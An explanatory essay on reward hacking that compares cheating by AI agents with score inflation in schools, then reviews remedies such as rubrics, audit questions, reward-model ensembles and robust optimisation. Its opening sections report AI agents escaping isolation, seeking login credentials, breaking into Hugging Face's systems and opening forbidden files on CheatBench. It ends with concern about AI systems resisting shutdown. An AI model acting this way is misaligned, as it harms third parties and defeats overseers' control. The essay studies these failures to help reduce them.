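In August 2026, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues) described a model trained on programming tasks with known flaws and then placed in simulated cybersecurity tests. Exame (2026) reports that the model tried to escape an isolated environment and obtain login credentials. According to Phan and colleagues, such models attacked simulated third-party systems to get higher rewards. The flaws were again deliberate, and Exame rightly warns against concluding that AI systems in normal use are looking for ways to cheat.

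### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, a month before that study appeared. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that can run commands and use other software to carry out a task. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Phan and colleagues note that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that OpenAI itself named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

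METR investigated separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

This is a case of agents pursuing the proxy, because working out how a scorer behaves helps them get a high score but has little to do with the skill being tested. But the agents broke in during a test, not during training, so whatever led them to target the scorer must have come from earlier. We can't tell from the incident which earlier rewards were responsible, or whether a different reward would have prevented it.

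Anthropic reviewed its own models' cybersecurity incidents in September 2026 and admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It was fixing or removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour, and it expected reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

### How often current models cheat

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, built CheatBench to measure the tendency directly. Its ten categories range from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, an AI agent gets a hard assignment that implies it should work honestly, such as a writing test for a job interview, along with a clue to material it should not use. The agent may notice the clue, but opening the material counts as cheating, even if the agent then ignores it, and so do some failed attempts. One category instead measures how far a model shifts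 its forecasts towards the user's opinions.

Average rates across the ten categories ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 per cent. In one protein-design task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's designs would misrepresent its abilities, but opened the colleague's file in the next step.

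The rates depended heavily on what the instructions said. Phan and colleagues repeated the tests with one of two short reminders added.

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To solve the problem itself and submit its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

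A reminder of the rules nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Phan and colleagues deliberately left the rules unstated in their main test, because people who hand over work rarely list every way of doing it dishonestly. That is reasonable, but it means the headline figures combine a willingness to break rules with a failure to infer them. The large drop for GPT-6 Astra suggests that much of its cheating came from failing to infer the rules, or at least that it follows rules far more reliably when they are stated.

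### Why Gray Swan's figures are so much lower

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes a test of reward hacking. The best models on the test, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had reward hacking rates between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives separate figures from the tracker, and three of the models it lists also appear in CheatBench.

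| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Both tests put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two. The tests differ most on GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan lists it among its best models, with a rate of at most 9.5 per cent, while CheatBench has it at 47 per cent. Fakti.bg reports 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version that CheatBench did not test.

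Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definition. Gray Swan defines reward hacking as exploiting a weakness in the objective or the marking to get a good result without completing the task. A model that opens a forbidden file and then does its own work has cheated under CheatBench's rules but might not meet Gray Swan's definition.

The wording of the tasks could matter even more. If Gray Swan's 25 scenarios state the rules plainly, the effect of reminders in CheatBench suggests a rate below 5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which set explicit limits and count any step outside them as cheating, offer some support for this explanation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus and between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models, with 475 runs per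 model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, finds a similar range, from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

CheatBench also makes honest success very rare, and in some categories impossible. Its checker for the writing test accepts only text that closely matches the other candidate's, and its checker for protein designs accepts only the planted ones. In the drawing competition, every valid entry stays in sixth place. An honest agent therefore fails repeatedly while a way to cheat is readily available. This is a good way to test what an agent does when it is stuck, but everyday work with a fair chance of success should less often tempt it to cheat.

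The average also depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematical research tasks and in no more than 20 per cent of the tasks in any other category. Without mathematics, its average would be about 5.6 per cent, close to Gray Swan's figure. The software used to run a model affects the average as well. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose program instead of its maker's own software, the model's average, excluding forecasting, rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent.

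A single rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on other tasks. A large difference between two models on the same test is more informative, especially when other tests agree, as they do for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but reports mixed results on whether they cheat more often. NIST, the American standards agency, cites experiments with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more often. Phan and colleagues also conclude, based on four kinds of task, that earlier models cheat less.

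Their own figures support this much better for Google's models than for OpenAI's. Averaged over all the examples of those four tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated about 14 per cent of the time and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash 85 per cent. GPT-5 cheated about 56 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 61, a difference that could easily be chance with around 20 examples of each task. On the writing test, GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-6 Astra, at 95 per cent against 35.

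## Remedies tried in schools and in AI training, and what they achieved

Both school authorities and AI developers have responded to misleading scores by adding more measures, making the measure harder to predict, looking for disagreement between measures, or pushing less hard for a high score. These remedies change the reward or the pressure to earn it. Anthropic instead changed its training instructions, which limited the wider effects of cheating but did not stop the cheating.

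### More measures, and how to combine them

The largest attempt to measure teaching more fully was the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation began in 2009 with about 3,000 American teachers who volunteered. Researchers rated each teacher by combining her pupils' gains on state tests, scores for her videotaped lessons, and a survey of her pupils about her classes. The following year they assigned classes to teachers at random within schools, so that no teacher would look better because she had been given easier pupils. Teachers with higher combined ratings produced larger gains, and the differences were on average about as large as the ratings had predicted.

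The best way to weight the measures depended on the goal. For English in the middle grades, the combination that best predicted gains on the state test gave 81 per cent of the weight to past gains on that test. Weighting the three measures equally lowered the correlation with state test gains from 0.69 to 0.53. But equal weights predicted gains on a more demanding test slightly better, with a correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.29, and produced more consistent ratings.

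Nothing depended on these ratings, which limits what they show about rewards. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses an argument by Koretz and Laura Hamilton that evidence gathered when little is at stake cannot justify using a test to hold schools to account. The Gates Foundation also supported three school districts and four groups of charter schools that used combined ratings in decisions about staff. RAND's final evaluation in 2018 found that the scheme had not achieved its goals for test scores or graduation. Nearly all teachers received good ratings. A head teacher who must keep working with the person she rates has a reason to be generous, so the lesson ratings may have become less informative once they affected decisions about staff.

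AI developers do something similar with *rubrics*. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, a language model marks the answer on each point, and a program adds up the marks to produce the reward. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions. These policies did better than policies rewarded with a single overall rating from a language model. Part of the medical result may be due to the test's format, since the test also used rubrics marked by a language model.

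Rubrics have failed in familiar ways. In 2025, Zenan Huang and colleagues found that the models they trained learned to open with praise for the user's question and close with praise for their own answer. In the 2026 experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, marking instructions that rewarded admirable qualities such as empathy made inappropriate agreement slightly more common.

A sum of several marks is still one proxy. It covers more of the goal than any single mark does, which can reduce the distortion in Baker's sense, but the agent can make up for a low mark on one part with easy points on another. In this invented example, a language model reads two answers to a question about a medicine and gives each answer a mark out of 10 for each of three qualities.

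| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Sum | Sum if accuracy must reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and clear, but with a dangerous dose | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| Plain and sound | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 21 |

Using the minimum score works better here because clarity can't make up for a dangerous dose. Huang and colleagues used a rule of this kind, in which failing a critical check, such as one for reward hacking, cancelled all other marks.

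A minimum does worse than a sum when the measures are noisy. If a city requires its teachers to pass five measures, and each independently fails a good teacher 10 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of good teachers will fail at least one. In a sum, such errors partly cancel. Like a pass mark, a minimum also gives no reward for effort above it. In AI training, it can leave a policy with nothing to learn from, because every attempt that falls short gets the same reward. Minimums therefore suit the few qualities whose absence would ruin the whole, if those qualities can be measured reliably. Neither minimums nor sums protect a quality that no measure covers.

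### Tests that teachers cannot predict

Adding measures does little good if teachers can rehearse for all of them. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed building the audit into the rewarded test, because separate audit tests often do not exist and pupils may try less hard on those that do. A self-monitoring test would mix ordinary questions with audit questions, which cover the same material but avoid the features that teachers have learned to expect.

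Suppose two schools both raise their scores on the ordinary questions by 20 percentage points, but scores on the audit questions rise by 18 points at the first school and only 4 at the second. Pupils answered both kinds of question on the same morning with the same reason to try, so a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the gap at the second school. That school has probably coached its pupils for the ordinary questions.

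*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of audit questions, on mathematics tests in three grades. The trials used tests on which earlier research had already found score inflation, to check whether the audit questions would detect it. The paper reports that they often worked as expected, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to find. This is encouraging evidence that audit questions can detect inflation, but it does not show that teachers teach differently when they know about the questions.

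Briggs (2010) states the main alternative in the title of a reply, *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An experiment like the one in Andhra Pradesh can show whether a reward caused learning, which audit questions alone cannot. But a state that already rewards every school has no comparison group, and it can still use audit questions to identify which schools' gains to doubt. This works only while the questions are unfamiliar. If the state reuses them, or counts them in the rewarded score and always writes them in the same style, teachers will prepare for them too.

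The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a way to pay teachers that lets the state change the whole test every year. At the start of the year, the state groups each pupil with pupils at other schools who have similar earlier scores. At the end, it calculates the share of the group that the pupil outscored, so a pupil who beats 12 of the 20 others gets 0.6. The teacher's bonus depends on the class average of these shares. Only the order of the pupils matters, so this year's test doesn't need to be on the same scale as last year's. This removes the main technical reason for repeating questions and formats, which teachers use to coach pupils for the test.

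Trials of payment by rank have had mixed results. In rural China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues found that it raised mathematics scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, while bonuses for average scores or average gains had little effect. In rural Uganda, it raised the share of pupils still attending school two years later from 56 to 60 per cent, mostly in schools that had mathematics textbooks. In Tanzania, a simpler scheme that paid for each skill a pupil mastered raised learning at least as much as payment by rank. Teachers there could see what they had to do to earn the simpler scheme's payments, whereas payment by rank depends on the results of pupils they have never met. The trials were too short to show whether new tests still limit coaching once teachers have seen several versions.

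School systems have shown little interest in either idea. In a 2020 passage quoted by Nonpartisan Education, Koretz wrote that such efforts to redesign tests "have sparked little additional research and have not affected practice".

### Reward models refreshed on new outputs

Training makes a policy's outputs less like those from which its reward model learned people's preferences. Developers can respond by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on those comparisons.

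In their 2017 work with video games, Christiano and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep collecting human comparisons throughout training. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, one program that played Pong, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies. The early comparisons came from weak play, in which a program that merely returned the ball looked good. Later comparisons would have included many long rallies and let people show that they preferred winning them.

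Anthropic applied the same idea to assistants in 2022 by retraining its reward models and policies about once a week on new human comparisons.

New comparisons can correct only those errors that raters notice. If an invented quotation convinces the raters, another thousand comparisons by similar people will train the reward model to score invented quotations highly more reliably. Collecting new comparisons therefore suits mistakes that people recognise at once, such as the endless rallies.

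### Reward models that disagree

A gap between results on state tests and the national assessment was a useful warning because schools prepared only for the state tests. Developers can look for similar warnings by training several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrusting an answer that only some of them score highly.

Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this in 2023 with an experiment modelled on the one by Gao and colleagues. They trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and used a larger model as the standard of quality. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

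Suppose the five reward models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another −0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 2.8 and 3.0. The second answer has a higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but a lower minimum, −0.5 against 0.9. Its two high scores probably come from quirks of the models that gave them, and using the lowest score as the reward keeps the policy from exploiting those quirks.

The two cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved final quality by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. As in Gao's work, though, quality was measured by another model's score.

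Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later the same year. They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members had also been pretrained separately. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles worked better, as one would expect if more varied models make more varied mistakes. But policies still learned to produce outputs that every member overrated, such as answers formatted as lists when the reward was for helpfulness.

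The members shared these errors because they had learned from the same comparisons. If raters favour lists, five reward models trained on their choices will all score lists too highly, so even the lowest of the five scores will be too high. Examination boards have the same problem when two examiners mark each essay. The second examiner catches the first one's careless mistakes, but both will reward long words if their marking guide awards marks for them. An ensemble is therefore a much better remedy for errors that arise by chance in training than for errors in the data.

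### Training against a whole set of plausible proxies

A developer can consider every reward that might plausibly be the true one, rather than a handful of trained models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from Laidlaw's definition, in which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the behaviour of a starting policy. Many possible true rewards fit that definition, so Liu and colleagues train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of them would be worst for it.

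The calculation is simpler than it sounds. Put both rewards in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average at zero. Any true reward that fits is then

r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder,

where the remainder is everything about the true reward that the proxy misses. Training raises the average proxy by an amount P. In the worst case, the remainder falls as far as the change in the policy's behaviour allows. The guaranteed change in the true reward is then

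r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy has moved, based on how often it takes each action in each situation. In an invented example, a cautious policy has P = 1 and χ² = 2, and an ambitious one has P = 2 and χ² = 10.

| Correlation r | Guaranteed change, cautious policy | Guaranteed change, ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.46 | +0.73 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
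| 0.5 | −0.37 | −1.12 |

Ambition is worthwhile when the proxy is very good. But at a correlation of 0.7, which many people would call strong, either policy could be worse than the one it replaced.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises movement away from the starting policy but relies on a single proxy. They used five simulated tasks with a known true reward. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewarded cars' speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. In the chat task, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one with 8 billion. The table gives the true reward in each task's own units, where higher is better. The worst case is in standard deviations, with the starting policy at zero.

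| Task | True reward, starting policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chat | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

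In every task, the new method has a better worst case than ORPO, which is what it is trained to improve. Its true reward is higher than ORPO's in two tasks and lower in three. This comparison somewhat favors ORPO, because it used the settings that gave the highest true reward, and a developer would not know which settings those were. Only the new method improved on the starting policy in all five tasks.

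Its worst case was still negative every time, so it never guaranteed an improvement. The figures also leave out situations the starting policy never met, where the true reward could be anything. Liu and colleagues got a stronger guarantee in two tasks by assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the traffic task, the worst case rose to +0.20 when those features were the ones in the proxy, but fell to −0.12 when they included commuting time, which the proxy had left out. Even a set of plausible rewards gives little protection to a feature that none of them includes.

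The developer also has to choose r. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave a true reward between 6.7 and 8.2, but every other value tried gave about 1 or less, far below the starting policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues found a good value, 0.4, by comparing worst cases. They suggest a moderate value when no better one is known, which is sensible advice but based on a few simulations.

The chat task also included an ensemble of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues had studied. It raised the proxy reward more than either of the other methods did, but raised the true reward less, to 16.12. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles alone are not enough, but say a developer could use one to build a better proxy and then apply their method to it.

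### Lower stakes

All these remedies try to improve what the agent pursues. Lowering the stakes instead keeps the measure as it is. People then have less reason to distort it, but also less reason to work for the improvements it does capture.

In 2001 Wales stopped publishing tables of schools' examination results, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared similar schools in the two countries and found that Welsh pupils' results at 16 fell behind, except in the top quarter of schools. Part of the difference may be score inflation in England, where the tables still gave schools a reason to coach pupils for the examinations. American evidence is less open to this objection because it comes from a national assessment that carried no rewards. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated that the No Child Left Behind Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on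 that assessment by 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but they found no such gain in reading. Removing all pressure on schools to raise scores would probably have meant losing some real learning in mathematics and little or none in reading.

### Limits on how far a policy may move

Developers usually limit how strongly an AI system is optimized for reward by limiting its KL divergence from the starting policy. But Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy with a small KL divergence can still produce rare outputs with enormous reward errors.

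The chi-squared measure in ORPO penalizes such outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, and the trained policy writes it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while chi-squared is about 100 because it divides the squared increase by the original frequency. This gives developers who worry about rare exploits a reason to prefer chi-squared.

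It is harder to use, because the developer has to estimate how much more often the new policy does things that the starting policy hardly ever did. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of ORPO trained its estimator too little, so its policies strayed into situations the starting policy had never visited. Training the estimator more thoroughly reduced this straying in the traffic and tomato tasks, but it also lowered the true reward in both.

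### What early stopping gives up

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in their simulations, but it also gave up a good deal of true reward. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward whose angle to the proxy is within the developer's limit could start to fall. At that point, typically only one of these rewards is about to fall, and most would still rise if training continued. Since most of their cases had no fall to prevent, using the rule everywhere would usually lose more true reward than it preserved. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential, as it might be for a program that controls a patient's insulin.

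Caution loses less when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, but the developer has to know the angle. Overestimating it stops training too soon, and underestimating it can allow as much harm as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also note that the exact calculation is infeasible in large environments, so a developer would have to use approximations there, which may be expensive and noisy.

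DeepSeek's brief use of reward models at the end of training was a cruder form of early stopping, based on observation instead of a formula.

### Neth's doubts about general cures

Neth considers whether any remedy could work in general, and finds a serious problem with each candidate. One reply to his theorems on harm is that perhaps nobody needs to write down a proxy. According to decision theory, an agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Neth answers that the axioms don't limit what the agent wants, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

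Changing the proxy over time is more promising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a person can reach the best state by always rewarding the features that currently matter most and least for the resources they use. This requires measurements, and Neth points out that all the other features must also stay constant in the meantime, which is hard to ensure for features that nobody can measure. He still accepts that replacing a proxy sometimes helps. On this view, critics often have good reason to dismiss a benchmark once AI systems pass it, because the benchmark was only a proxy for intelligence and its gaps have become visible.

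He adds that a set of proxies can miss what none of them measures, as happened with ensembles and with commuting time. His remaining rule, to stop when things get worse, still requires someone to find out why they are getting worse. If children in a city read less after it introduces a bonus, the cause may be the bonus, or it may be that the children have new phones. Institutions may also have legal or political reasons to continue anyway. For AI systems, the rule also assumes that the system won't prevent people from switching it off.

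### Replies open to a practitioner

Neth asks why anyone would use a proxy if they could measure what they wanted. In practice, measuring it every time is too expensive. A developer cannot have experts spend an hour on each of a million training outputs, but can have them do so for a few hundred. If experts compare 200 pairs of answers from before and after training, the share of pairs in which they prefer the newer answer is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large decline, but detecting a slight one would take several thousand pairs. The developer must also keep the results out of the reward, or the experts' judgement becomes another target.

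A comparison group helps show what caused a change. If a city introduces a bonus in half of its schools, chosen at random, other changes, such as new telephones, will affect both halves alike, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the bonus. For the same reason, a developer can keep the previous version of a model running for some users.

The people in charge can guard against institutional pressure to carry on by deciding beforehand what result would make them stop. OpenAI made such a commitment after the GPT-4o update.

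Delayed harm is the hardest of Neth's objections to answer. Texas officials could not have measured pupils' adult earnings in time, but they could have counted the pupils whom schools moved into special education.
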